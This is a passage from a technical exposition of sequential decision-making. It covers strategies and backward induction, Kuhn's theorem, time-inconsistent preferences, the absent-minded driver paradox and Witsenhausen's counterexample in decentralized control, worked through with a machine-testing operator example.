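| test, repair after either light | 2 | 5.50 |
| test, run after red, repair after green | 2 | 4.44 |
| skip, run | 4 | 7.00 |
| skip, repair | 4 | 6.00 |

### Rules for histories that will not occur

An operator's strategy includes a rule for what to do without a test, even if the operator always tests. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that this makes a strategy different from an ordinary plan of action. Someone who plans to take the train doesn't usually plan where to park. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, had already argued that the usual interpretation of "strategy" is inconsistent with how game theorists apply the concept. Rubinstein proposed that in equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing only their own strategy, a strategy describes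 the player's plan together with the considerations that make it optimal.

Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that, in a game, the extra rules can represent what the other players believe. Suppose a firm is considering entering a monopolist's market. If it expects a price war, it will stay out, and the monopolist will never have to fight one. The monopolist's rule "fight any entrant" then affects the outcome only through the firm's belief in it. Osborne and Rubinstein acknowledge that this reading makes it awkward to speak of a player choosing a strategy, because we don't normally choose what others believe about us.

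A lone operator has no other players to convince, but still needs the extra rules to evaluate the actions that the strategy rejects. Suppose a test cost 1.5 instead of 0.5. Testing and acting on the result would then be worth 6.56, which is less than running an untested machine (7) but more than repairing it (6). The operator should therefore test only if they would otherwise repair the machine, so they have to decide what to do without a test before deciding whether to test.

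*Sequential Games* defends full strategies on similar grounds, since a person who plans backwards from the end arrives at one. The book also accepts that a person could plan forwards, by choosing the best of the reduced strategies. *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* (Roy, 2005) argues that the concept of strategy is adequate for the plans of ideal agents. Plans have a further role for agents with limited reasoning, for whom constructing the decision problem matters as much as finding the best move.

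### Backward induction

*Backward induction*, or folding back, starts with the last choice, which here is whether to run the machine or repair it. On average, running it is worth 3.41 after a red light, 9.49 after a green light and 7 after a skipped test. Repairing it is worth 6 in all three cases, so the operator should repair the machine after a red light and run it otherwise.

We can now replace each of these choices with the value of its best action. After subtracting the cost of the test, a red light is worth 5.5 and a green one 8.99. At step one, testing is therefore worth 0.41 × 5.5 + 0.59 × 8.99 = 7.56 and skipping is worth 7, so the operator should test. These four comparisons give a full strategy, which includes running the machine if there was no test.

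In general, let $V^*(h)$ be the highest expected payoff that the agent can achieve after history $h$. For a complete history, $V^*(h_T) = r(h_T)$. For shorter ones,

$$V^*(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o} p(o \mid h, a)\, V^*(hao).$$

The calculation is called *expectimax* because it alternates between a maximum over the agent's actions and an expectation over the environment's observations. Hay describes the resulting agent as planning its whole life before its first action, taking every possible sequence of inputs into account. The agent could also postpone most of this planning and calculate afresh at each step. Since $V^*(h)$ depends only on what can happen after $h$, it would make the same choices either way, except perhaps where two actions are equally good.

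### Why the best actions make the best strategy

Backward induction considers one action at a time, so it isn't obvious that no cleverly coordinated strategy could do better. To prove it, let $V^{\pi}(h)$ be the expected payoff of an agent that has reached $h$ and follows $\pi$ from there. We show that $V^{\pi}(h) \le V^*(h)$ for every strategy and history. For complete histories both sides equal the payoff. Now suppose the claim holds for all histories one step longer than $h$. Then

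$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{a} d(a \mid h) \sum_{o} p(o \mid h,a)\, V^{\pi}(hao) \;\le\; \sum_{a} d(a \mid h) \sum_{o} p(o \mid h,a)\, V^*(hao) \;\le\; V^*(h).$$

The first inequality uses the claim for the longer histories. The second holds because an average is never more than the largest number averaged. Working back to the empty history shows that no strategy is worth more than $V^*(h_0)$. A strategy that chooses a maximising action at every history turns both inequalities into equalities, so it reaches this value. If several actions tie for best at some histories, the strategy reaches the same value whichever of them it chooses at each one.

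Hay's converse claim, that every optimal agent has the expectimax form, needs qualification. As *Sequential Games* explains, a strategy with the highest value at the outset has to be optimal only at histories it reaches with positive probability. In our example, two of the 16 strategies tie for the highest value, 7.56, although one of them includes the inferior instruction to repair an untested machine.

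The proof depends on three premises. The first is perfect recall, which lets the agent choose a separate action at each history. An operator who forgets the colour of the light before acting must take the same action on red and green, and can then earn at most 6.5 with a test.

The second premise is invariance, because we used the same $p$ for every strategy. This premise fails with the supplier who reads maintenance plans. If the operator never tests, the supplier sends machines with a fault probability of 0.6, so running one is worth 4 and repairing it, which is worth 6, is better. If the operator tests one machine in a hundred, running an untested machine is worth 7, so running is better. The best action without a test now depends on how often the operator tests, so we cannot choose that action before deciding how often to test.

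The third premise is that the agent's utility function does not change. At step two, the agent must maximise the same expected utility that the calculation for step one relied on.

We can also check a strategy without recalculating everything, by using the *one-deviation principle*. A strategy is optimal from every history onwards if and only if the agent can never gain by changing the action at a single history and leaving the other rules alone. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by considering the improvement that changes the fewest actions. From the point where the last change occurs, it is the only change, and it must be an improvement by itself, since otherwise we could drop it and have an improvement with fewer changes.

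The check has to include histories that cannot occur under the strategy. Suppose an operator skips the test and would run the machine whatever the display showed. This strategy is worth 7. Testing without changing the other rules would be worth 6.5, and repairing after a skipped test would be worth 6, so neither change helps, even though a strategy worth 7.56 is available. The mistake is in the rule for a red light, which the operator never uses because they skip the test.

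If the interaction never ends, the principle requires that events in the distant future have little effect on the total payoff. Suppose a workshop receives a prize only if it services a machine every day forever. A workshop that never services the machine would gain nothing by servicing it on one day, or on any finite number of days, but it would receive the prize if it serviced the machine every day.

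### What planning costs

With two actions and two observations at every step, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, complete histories of ten steps. Backward induction has to choose an action at about 350,000 shorter histories. Each further step multiplies the work by four, and for twenty steps there are about a trillion complete histories. Comparing strategies one by one would take far more computation, because even the reduced strategies for ten steps number $2^{1023}$, which has 308 digits. Leike describes the optimal solution to planning as mathematically clear, and the difficulty as finding a reasonable solution with limited computation.

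Belief states can reduce the work, because histories with the same belief and the same number of steps left can share one calculation. This works well for repeated tests of one machine, but in many other problems almost every history leads to a different belief. Wu notes that planning with a hidden state is *PSPACE-complete* in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

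Planning is much easier in a Markov decision process, where the agent sees the full state. Wu proves that for any strategy that uses the history, there is one that uses only the current state and gives every pair of state and action the same probability at every step. The new rule chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\bar d_t(a \mid s) = \frac{P^{\pi}(\text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t)}{P^{\pi}(\text{state } s \text{ at step } t)}.$$

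If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the two strategies have the same value, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the past. If the process also continues forever and rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, the agent can use the same decision rule at every step. With ten states and two actions, there are then only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ deterministic strategies to consider.

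### Two ways to randomise

An agent can randomise in two ways. It can draw a whole deterministic strategy at random before it starts and then follow it, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*, or it can draw an action at random separately at each history, which they call a *behaviour strategy*. The decision rules $d_t(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ form a behaviour strategy.

A mixed strategy for the operator requires 15 numbers, because its 16 probabilities add up to 1. A behaviour strategy requires only four, one for each history at which the operator chooses. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that mixed strategies allow no more kinds of behaviour than behaviour strategies do if the player has perfect recall. *Kuhn's theorem* states that for every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that gives every history the same probability, whatever the environment or the other players do. The converse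 also holds.

Suppose the operator draws one of three strategies, each of which includes running an untested machine:

- with probability 1/2, test, repair after red and run after green;
- with probability 1/4, test and run after either light;
- with probability 1/4, skip the test.

Under the mixed strategy, the operator tests with probability 3/4. An inspector who sees a test and a red light can rule out the third strategy, so the probability that the operator drew the first one, and will therefore repair the machine, is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. In the equivalent behaviour strategy, the operator tests with probability 3/4, repairs after a red light with probability 2/3, and otherwise always runs the machine. The history "test, red, repair, works" has probability 1/2 × 0.41 = 0.205 under the mixed strategy and 3/4 × 2/3 × 0.41 = 0.205 under the behaviour strategy.

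The general proof does the same at every history. Let $Q(h)$ be the total probability of the deterministic strategies that allow $h$, which are those that prescribe each of the agent's actions in $h$. Let $Q(h, a)$ be the total for those that also prescribe $a$ next. Define

$$d(a \mid h) = \frac{Q(h,a)}{Q(h)}$$

wherever $Q(h)$ is positive, and choose any probabilities elsewhere. A new observation does not rule out any of the agent's strategies, so $Q(hao) = Q(h,a)$. When we multiply the rules along a history, each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator, and what remains is the total probability of the strategies that prescribe all the listed actions. Under the mixed strategy, the agent's factor in the product formula is this same number. For the other direction, we give each deterministic strategy $f$ the probability $\prod_h d(f(h) \mid h)$, as if the agent tossed all its coins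 in advance.

A mixed strategy can link actions in a way that a behaviour strategy cannot. For example, an operator might toss one coin to choose between "repair after red, run after green" and the reverse. The two responses are then always opposite, whereas separate coins would sometimes make them the same. This link doesn't affect the outcome because no history contains both a red and a green light. Actions within one history can also be linked, but a behaviour strategy can reproduce those links if the agent remembers its earlier actions. Heymann and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous actions and show that perfect recall is also necessary for the equivalence. The standard example of imperfect recall is the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell two exits apart.

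A lone agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise. The value of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the values of deterministic strategies, so at least one deterministic strategy in the mixture is as good as the mixture itself. The operator's mixture above has value 1/2 × 7.56 + 1/4 × 6.5 + 1/4 × 7 ≈ 7.16, which is less than the 7.56 of its best deterministic strategy. By Kuhn's theorem, the same holds for behaviour strategies. *Sequential Games* therefore offers other interpretations of the probabilities, such as the fraction of a population that follows each strategy, or another person's beliefs about what the agent will do.

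This argument also needs invariance. Suppose the supplier reads maintenance plans and a test costs 2. An operator who always tests can earn 6.06. One who never tests receives the worse machines and can earn 6 by repairing them all. But an operator who tests one machine in a hundred at random receives the better machines and runs the rest untested, which is worth 0.01 × 6.06 + 0.99 × 7 = 6.99. Randomising helps here, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the other side can exploit a predictable player.

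### When the criterion changes over time

Suppose an honest supplier owes the operator a refund and offers either 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11. The operator counts money received today at full value and money received later at half. On day 1, the 15 is worth 7.5 and the 10 is worth 5, so the operator plans to wait for the 15. On day 10, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is still worth 7.5, so the operator takes the 10.

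The plan fails because the operator maximises a different quantity on day 10 than on day 1, even though the operator has forgotten nothing and learned nothing unexpected. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, or dynamic inconsistency. As a result, an agent that plans once and carries out its plan behaves differently from one that replans each day.

The reversal doesn't occur if each day of delay reduces a reward by the same factor $\gamma$. The ratio of the later payment's value to the earlier one's is then $15\gamma$ to 10 on both day 1 and day 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 the operator waits for the 15, and if it is 0.5 the operator takes the 10, but the preference doesn't change in either case as the dates approach. This is *exponential discounting*, and *Being serious about non-commitment* attributes its consistency to the fact that the comparison doesn't depend on how far away the rewards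 are. The same paper points out that people's preferences do seem to change with time, which suggests a discount rate that is higher for short delays than for long ones.

The weights don't have to be exponential if they belong to dates instead of delays. An operator could give day 11 half the weight of day 10 and be consistent, as long as it uses the same ratio when planning on any earlier day. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies this more general case, in which the discount function may change with the agent's age, and characterises the functions that lead an agent to change its plan.

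People also sometimes decide in advance which risks they will accept, then abandon that decision as events unfold (Shefrin 2025). This can happen even if they apply the same criterion throughout, as long as that criterion isn't an expected utility. Suppose the operator wants the highest expected payoff among strategies with at most a 5 per cent chance that the machine fails. In advance, "test, repair after red, run after green" is acceptable, because the machine fails in only 3 per cent of cases. Once the light is green, though, the chance of failure is 0.03/0.59, or 5.1 per cent, so the operator has to repair the machine. The operator therefore earns 5.5 after either light, which is less than the 6 from repairing the machine without a test.

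### Commitment and consistent planning

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described two remedies for people who foresee that they will change their minds. The first is *commitment*, which means acting today to ensure that one will later do what seems best today. On day 1, the operator could instruct the supplier to pay only on day 11. This raises the value of the refund, as judged on day 1, from 5 to 7.5, so the operator would pay up to 2.5 for the arrangement. On day 10, the operator would pay up to 2.5 to cancel it, so the commitment works only if cancelling is impossible or costs more than 2.5.

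When an agent cannot commit to a plan, Strotz recommended *consistent planning*, in which the agent looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". We can still find this plan by backward induction, but we have to evaluate each choice by the preferences the agent will have when making it.

Suppose the supplier also offers 6 on day 9. An operator who expects to keep to the original plan turns down the 6, because receiving 15 on day 11 has a present value of 7.5. A day later, this operator takes the 10. An operator who plans consistently knows on day 9 that they would take the 10 if they waited. That 10 is worth only 5 to them on day 9, so they take the 6.

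| Operator | Receives | Value on day 1 | Value on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| commits on day 1 | 15 on day 11 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| expects to keep to the plan, but doesn't | 10 on day 10 | 5 | 5 |
| plans consistently | 6 on day 9 | 3 | 6 |

The consistent planner makes the better choice on day 9 given what will happen on day 10, yet it receives the least money and does worst by its day 1 preferences. Consistent planning keeps the agent from relying on intentions it will abandon, but the agent's preferences at different times still conflict. The two kinds of planner sometimes behave the same way. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that a saver with logarithmic utility saves the same amount under either kind of planning.

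A consistent planner cannot freely choose its later decision rules. It has to predict them, just as it predicts the environment's responses. This resembles a game between the agent at different times, and later authors have analysed it as one. *On a Non-Standard Stochastic Control Problem* (2008) defines an equilibrium policy as one that is optimal to carry out now, given that the agent will carry it out in future. Lattimore and Hutter show that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its discount function is inconsistent, but the policy need not be unique. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) studies decisions in continuous time, where the agent can commit itself only for a vanishingly short period, and finds that an economy with several generations can have more than one equilibrium. The rational decision now may then depend on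 which equilibrium the agent expects its later decisions to follow.

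## When the agent forgets or acts through several parts

Suppose the workshop's display also shows green when there has been no test, and that by step two the operator has forgotten which button they pressed. Green now means either that a test found no fault or that nobody tested. The probability that a machine showing green is faulty is 0.05 if the operator always tests, 0.21 if they test half the time, and 0.30 if they never test. The operator's belief therefore depends on their strategy, so policy independence, under which an agent with perfect recall has the same belief whatever its strategy, no longer holds.

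### Why the strategy does not cancel

Let $d(\text{test})$ and $d(\text{skip})$ be the probabilities in the operator's first decision rule. Each joint probability with a green light is now a sum over two histories:

$$P(\text{faulty, green}) = 0.03\,d(\text{test}) + 0.30\,d(\text{skip}),$$
$$P(\text{sound, green}) = 0.56\,d(\text{test}) + 0.70\,d(\text{skip}).$$

For an operator who remembers testing, only the first term in each line remains, and $d(\text{test})$ cancels when we divide. Here the lines have no common factor to cancel. An operator who tosses a coin gets 0.165 in the first line and 0.63 in the second, which gives 0.165/(0.165 + 0.63), or about 0.21.

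In general, the agent knows only its memory state $m$, and several histories may lead to it. With $E(s,h)$ as the environment's part of the joint probability,

$$P^{\pi}(s, m) = \sum_{h \text{ leading to } m} \Big[\prod_k d_k(a_k \mid m_{k-1})\Big] E(s, h).$$

This assumes that the memory update is deterministic. Forgetting is harmless if all the merged histories give the same belief, as when an operator forgets which of two lights came on first and the order is irrelevant to the belief. Otherwise, the belief is an average over the merged histories, with weights that depend on the strategy.

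With the original fault rate, the operator loses nothing by forgetting, because the probability of a fault after green never exceeds 0.30 and repairing is worthwhile only above 0.40. An operator who knows that they always test still earns 7.56.

If half the machines are faulty, the operator should run the machine after a green light if they always test (fault probability 0.11) and repair it if they never test (0.50). The strategy "never test, repair after either light" is worth 6. Adding only the test lowers the value to 5.5, and switching only to running after green lowers it to 5. Making both changes, so that the operator always tests and repairs only after red, raises it to 6.8. Control theorists call a strategy *person-by-person optimal* if changing any one rule cannot improve it. A forgetful agent's strategy can meet this condition without being the best, so the one-deviation principle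 does not extend to such agents.

Backward induction fails for the same reason, since the best action after green depends on a rule that the calculation has not yet reached. The course notes *Designer's Approach* trace the failure to one step of the usual proof, which replaces the expected future payoff with what the agent now expects its estimate of that payoff to be at the next time step. This replacement is valid only if the agent will still know everything it knows now.

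### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make an agent disagree with its own plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver approaching two motorway exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At an exit, the driver cannot tell which one it is because they cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

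A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who never leaves gets 1. Choosing between these two plans at random before setting out gives at most 1. But suppose the driver randomises at each exit and continues with probability $p$. The expected payoff is then

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. Kuhn's theorem does not apply here because the driver lacks perfect recall, and a lone agent gains by randomising.

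On the road, the driver reconsiders. Under this plan, 15 trips include 15 visits to the first exit and on average 10 to the second, so the driver believes that this is the first exit with probability 3/5. If the driver now adopts a new probability $p$ of continuing, to use here and at any later exit, the expected payoff seems to be

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\,(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}\,(4 - 3p).$$

This expected payoff is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at $p = 2/3$. The driver therefore wants to leave more often than planned, although nothing unforeseen has happened. A driver who always uses $p = 1/3$ averages only 1 per trip instead of 4/3.

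The calculation on the road has two weaknesses. First, it weights each trip by the number of exits the driver visits, so trips that reach the second exit, the only ones with a positive payoff, count twice. This is why the original plan seems to be worth 1.6 instead of 4/3. Second, it keeps the belief of 3/5 from the old plan while changing the plan. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should believe with probability 3/4 that this is the first exit. If we require the belief and the plan to match, the calculation gives $p = 4/9$. That plan is worth about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

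Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reject the assumption that the driver can change both choices at once. At an exit, the driver controls only the choice there and has to take the behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose that behaviour is to continue with probability 2/3. Continuing is then worth $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$ if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving is also worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan. With any other probability, the driver would have a reason to change it. Piccione and Rubinstein had considered a similar condition, treating the driver at each exit as a separate self.

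One can object that the driver reasons the same way at both exits, so whatever persuades the driver to change the plan at one would do so at the other. Aumann, Hart and Perry agree that the two choices will be the same, but deny that making one brings about the other. More than one strategy can meet their condition, as the workshop example showed when "never test, always repair" passed. The agent then needs the advance calculation to select the best of them.

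*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (Gilboa, 1997) avoids the conflict by changing the model. Two agents with the same interests each make one decision, and neither knows who comes first. No agent then acts twice with the same information, so the paradox disappears. The advance calculation remains the standard for judging the whole trip, as it was for Aumann, Hart and Perry.

### Planning over rules instead of actions

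In the *designer's approach*, a designer makes the whole plan before the agent starts. The designer knows the system model and how the agent's memory works but will not see any observations. For each step, the designer chooses a complete decision rule, such as "repair after red, run after green", instead of an action.

To plan step by step, the designer needs a summary of the earlier choices. The joint distribution of the hidden state and the memory state is enough. Let $\mu_t(s,m)$ be the probability that they are $s$ and $m$ after step $t$. It is an unconditional probability because the designer has observed nothing. With the kernels for dynamics, sensing and memory,

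$$\mu_t(s',m') = \sum_{s,m,a,o} \mu_{t-1}(s,m)\,d_t(a \mid m)\,\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\sigma(o \mid s')\,q(m' \mid m,o).$$

We can write this as $\mu_t = H(d_t)\,\mu_{t-1}$, where $H(d_t)$ is a linear map. If $r(s,a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ in state $s$, the dynamic program is

$$W_{T+1}(\mu) = 0, \qquad W_t(\mu) = \max_{d}\Big[\sum_{s,m,a}\mu(s,m)\,d(a \mid m)\,r(s,a) + W_{t+1}\big(H(d)\mu\big)\Big].$$

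The current distribution and the chosen rule determine the next distribution exactly, so the designer doesn't need to average over possible next values of $\mu$. After working backwards, the designer starts from the known $\mu_0$, reads off the best first rule, calculates $\mu_1$, reads off the second rule, and so on. The agent needs only the resulting list of rules.

Take the forgetful operator with half the machines faulty, and let $x$ be the probability of testing. The best rule after red is to repair. If the operator also repairs after green, the whole strategy is worth $6 - 0.5x$, and if the operator runs the machine after green, it is worth $5 + 1.8x$. The designer can choose the better of these for each $x$:

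$$\max(6 - 0.5x,\; 5 + 1.8x).$$

The value falls from 6 at $x = 0$ to about 5.78 at $x = 0.43$, then rises to 6.8 at $x = 1$. The lower peak, at $x = 0$, corresponds to the strategy that no single change could improve. Because the value is the maximum of a set of straight lines, it is highest at one end of the range, so the designer never needs a rule that randomises.

The driver does not contradict this, because the designer's program assumes that the agent knows which step it is, and the driver doesn't. With a clock that showed whether this was the first or the second exit, the driver could continue at the first, leave at the second, and get a payoff of 4. Without one, the driver has to use the same $p$ at both exits, so the payoff contains $p^2$ and the best $p$ can lie between 0 and 1.

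The main drawback of the approach is the number of rules. With two actions and twenty memory states, there are about a million deterministic rules at each step. The designer must also find the best rule for every distribution $\mu$ that might occur, and $\mu$ has one entry for each combination of hidden state and memory state. The work for one distribution does not grow with the length of the plan, but the number of distributions that earlier rules can produce may grow exponentially with that length.

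In a task with no end, the best rule for a given $\mu$ is the same at every step. But $\mu$ keeps changing, so the agent's rule may have to change too. This is why a changing rule beat every fixed one in Sinha and Mahajan's row of cells.

The approach goes back to Witsenhausen, who called it the *standard form*. Researchers later rediscovered it under the name "occupation MDP". Witsenhausen did not show that each step of the program is well defined when observations and actions are continuous. In *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, Yüksel (2018) proved this for a modified version.

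### Witsenhausen's counterexample

For a heated room with normally distributed noise and quadratic costs, the best control rule is linear if the controller remembers everything. Some engineers conjectured that the best rule would be linear even without full memory. Witsenhausen (1968) refuted this conjecture in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* with a problem that has only two actions.

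The starting state $x_0$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and shifts it by $u_1$. The second sees the result through noise $v$, which has variance 1, and subtracts $u_2$:

$$x_1 = x_0 + u_1, \qquad y = x_1 + v, \qquad x_2 = x_1 - u_2, \qquad \text{cost} = k^2u_1^2 + x_2^2.$$

The first controller has perfect information, but the cost includes a penalty on its action. The second has no such penalty but sees only $y$. If the second controller also knew $x_0$, the total cost would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could subtract $x_0$. Başar notes in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* that we can equally regard the two controllers as one agent that acts twice and forgets its first observation.

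Most researchers use the benchmark values $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate $x_0$ from a noisy reading, and its mean squared error is 25/26, or 0.9615. If the first controller cancels $x_0$ completely, the second has nothing to do, but the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

A linear first rule multiplies the state by some number $\lambda$, so that $x_1 = \lambda x_0$. The best response of the second controller is then linear too, and the total cost is

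$$k^2\sigma^2(1-\lambda)^2 + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{1+\lambda^2\sigma^2}.$$

The cost is lowest at two values of $\lambda$, 0.958 and 0.042, so the first controller should either leave the state almost unchanged or cancel almost all of it. Both options have a cost of $1 - k^2 = 0.96$, only 0.16 per cent less than the cost of doing nothing, as Zhu and Başar (2026) calculate in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*.

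Witsenhausen's alternative moves every positive $x_0$ to 5 and every negative one to −5. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, and noise with standard deviation 1 pushes the reading across zero about three times in ten million. The second-stage cost is therefore close to zero. The first-stage cost is $2k^2\sigma^2(1-\sqrt{2/\pi})$, or 0.4042, and the total is 0.4043. This is less than half the cost of the best linear pair, so no linear pair is optimal.

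The first action changes the state and also gives the second controller information about it. A linear rule conveys this information poorly because it leaves $x_1$ normally distributed, with values close enough together that noise makes them hard to distinguish. Such a rule can reduce the error only by shrinking all the values, which incurs a large penalty. Rounding the state to a few well-separated values makes the reading easy to interpret without removing most of the state.

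This works only if the second controller knows the first one's rule. Suppose the second controller reads $y = 2$. The best estimate of $x_1$ is 1.92 if the first controller did nothing, but almost exactly 5 if it moved the state to 5 or −5. The reading and the physics are the same in both cases, but the right belief differs, as it did after the green light.

Witsenhausen expressed the trade-off in a formula. With the best second rule, the total cost is

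$$k^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - x_0)^2\big] + 1 - I(y),$$

where $I(y)$ is the Fisher information of the reading, here a measure of how sharply its distribution varies. The designer wants small shifts and high information. This cost is not a convex function of the first rule, so it can have many local minima, and a search that improves the rule in small steps may stop at a poor one.

The difficulty comes from the form of the cost as well as the missing memory. In Başar's problem, the second controller has the same information but must estimate the original $x_0$ instead of the shifted state, while the first is penalized for the size of the signal $x_1$ it sends. If the signal has mean square $\alpha$, the noisy channel can carry at most $\tfrac12\log(1+\alpha)$ units of information, and reducing the mean squared error to $\beta$ requires at least $\tfrac12\log(\sigma^2/\beta)$. Therefore $\beta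 \ge \sigma^2/(\alpha+1)$. A pair of linear rules reaches this bound, so no other pair can do better. In Witsenhausen's problem, the cost also contains a product of the two controllers' choices, $x_1u_2$, and this argument does not work.

### The benchmark costs

Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but could not find it. Nobody has since written one down for the benchmark values, and researchers have instead looked for better numerical rules.

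| First rule | Possible values of $x_1$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | any | 0.9615 |
| best linear rule | any | 0.9600 |
| Witsenhausen's two values | ±5 | 0.4043 |
| two values, best spacing | about ±4 | 0.3648 |
| four values | four levels | 0.190 |
| seven sloped steps | close to seven levels | 0.1673 |
| eight sloped steps | close to eight levels | 0.1669 |

Zhu and Başar give the figure for the best spacing, and *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) lists the results for four values and for seven steps. More levels help because the first controller does not have to move the state as far. With two levels at ±5, an $x_0$ of 0.1 has to move by 4.9. In the seven-step rule, which Lee, Lau and Ho published in 2001, the levels are near 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, so most shifts are below 3.4. The steps slope slightly,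 which saves the first controller a little more effort.

*Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Karlsson, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) gives the eight-step rule. Its first-stage cost is 0.1348 and its second-stage cost is 0.0321. Compared with Witsenhausen's rule, the first controller's cost is about 0.27 lower, but the second controller makes somewhat larger errors because the levels are closer together. Later searches have improved the total only slightly, so the best known cost is still about 0.167.

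In 2025, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* derived two equations that an optimal pair of rules must satisfy, one for each rule given the other. Solving them numerically gave a cost of 0.1713, and using Lee, Lau and Ho's levels in the same method gave 0.1669. These costs are averages over 600,000 random draws. The same procedure gives 0.9587 for the best linear rule, whose exact cost is 0.96, so the procedure's error is much larger than the differences between the best rules, and we cannot use it to rank them. The paper also argues that the equations have a unique solution. This cannot be right for the benchmark, because Witsenhausen had found three linear pairs that satisfy the conditions, none of them optimal.

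In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) proved when a linear pair is best. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, it is best for every $k$. For larger $\sigma$, it is best only when $k$ is above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, far above the benchmark's $k$ of 0.2. At $\sigma = 1$ it is about 1.57, which contradicts the 2025 paper's conclusion that linear rules are optimal at $k = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. That paper relied on a numerical solution that was almost linear, but close to the threshold the gain from a nonlinear rule can be too small to detect. Lu and Li's own search found an improvement at only 39 of the 106 points they tested below the threshold.

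Below the threshold, the ratio $x_1/x_0$ under the best first rule keeps moving between two different limits as $x_0$ grows. If a formula built from polynomials and exponentials gives a bounded ratio, that ratio converges, so no such formula can describe the best rule exactly. However, *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that rules for a version with finitely many observations and actions can perform as close to optimally as desired if the grid is fine enough.

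With more controllers in a row, those in the middle have to both read a signal and send one. Zhu and Başar study three controllers, where the first two use linear rules and only the last one's action adds nothing to the cost. At the benchmark values, they find three local minima: the first controller cancels nearly everything, the first two leave nearly everything to the last, or the first two share the work. Sharing has a cost of 0.901, compared with 0.958 for each of the other two. Sharing is best only if the variance of $x_0$ is between about 21.9 and 28.2, and the best rules change abruptly at either limit.

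### Controllers that share some information

In most teams, the controllers share more information than Witsenhausen's two do. In *Decentralized stochastic control*, Mahajan and Mannan (2013) list four arrangements, which differ in what information all the controllers share and what each has alone.

| Arrangement | Known to all | Known to one controller |
|---|---|---|
| complete sharing | everything anyone has observed or done | nothing |
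| sharing with a delay of $k$ steps | everything up to $k$ steps ago | its own last $k$ steps |
| sharing every $k$ steps | everything up to the last exchange | its own steps since then |
| no sharing | nothing | its own whole record |

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2013) develops the general form of the *common-information method*, which uses this division. The method introduces a hypothetical coordinator who knows only the common information $c_t$ and gives each controller $i$ a *prescription* $\gamma^i_t$, a map from that controller's private information $\ell^i_t$ to an action. The controller applies the prescription to its private information to choose its action. No real coordinator is needed, because every controller knows $c_t$ and can work out all the prescriptions itself.

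The coordinator has perfect recall, since nothing that has become common is ever lost. Its belief covers everything it cannot see, both the hidden state and the private information:

$$b_t(s, \ell^1, \dots, \ell^n) = P(s, \ell^1, \dots, \ell^n \mid c_t, \gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_{t-1}).$$

Prescriptions are the coordinator's actions, and it remembers them. Policy independence therefore holds for the coordinator, and backward induction works again:

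$$V_t(b) = \max_{\gamma}\Big[\bar r(b, \gamma) + \sum_{z} P(z \mid b, \gamma)\,V_{t+1}(b')\Big].$$

Here $\bar r(b,\gamma)$ is the expected payoff at this step, $z$ is whatever becomes common next, and $b'$ is the belief after learning it.

Suppose two mechanics test the same machine, which is faulty with probability 0.3. Each has a separate device with the usual accuracy and sees only that device's light. The tests are free. Either mechanic can repair the machine for 4, and the workshop pays twice if both do. A mechanic working alone should repair after a red light. If both follow this rule, the workshop earns an average of 9.97 − 3.28 = 6.69 after repair costs. The coordinator compares all sixteen pairs of prescriptions and finds a better one: one mechanic repairs after red and the other never repairs. This earns 9.70 − 1.64 = 8.06.

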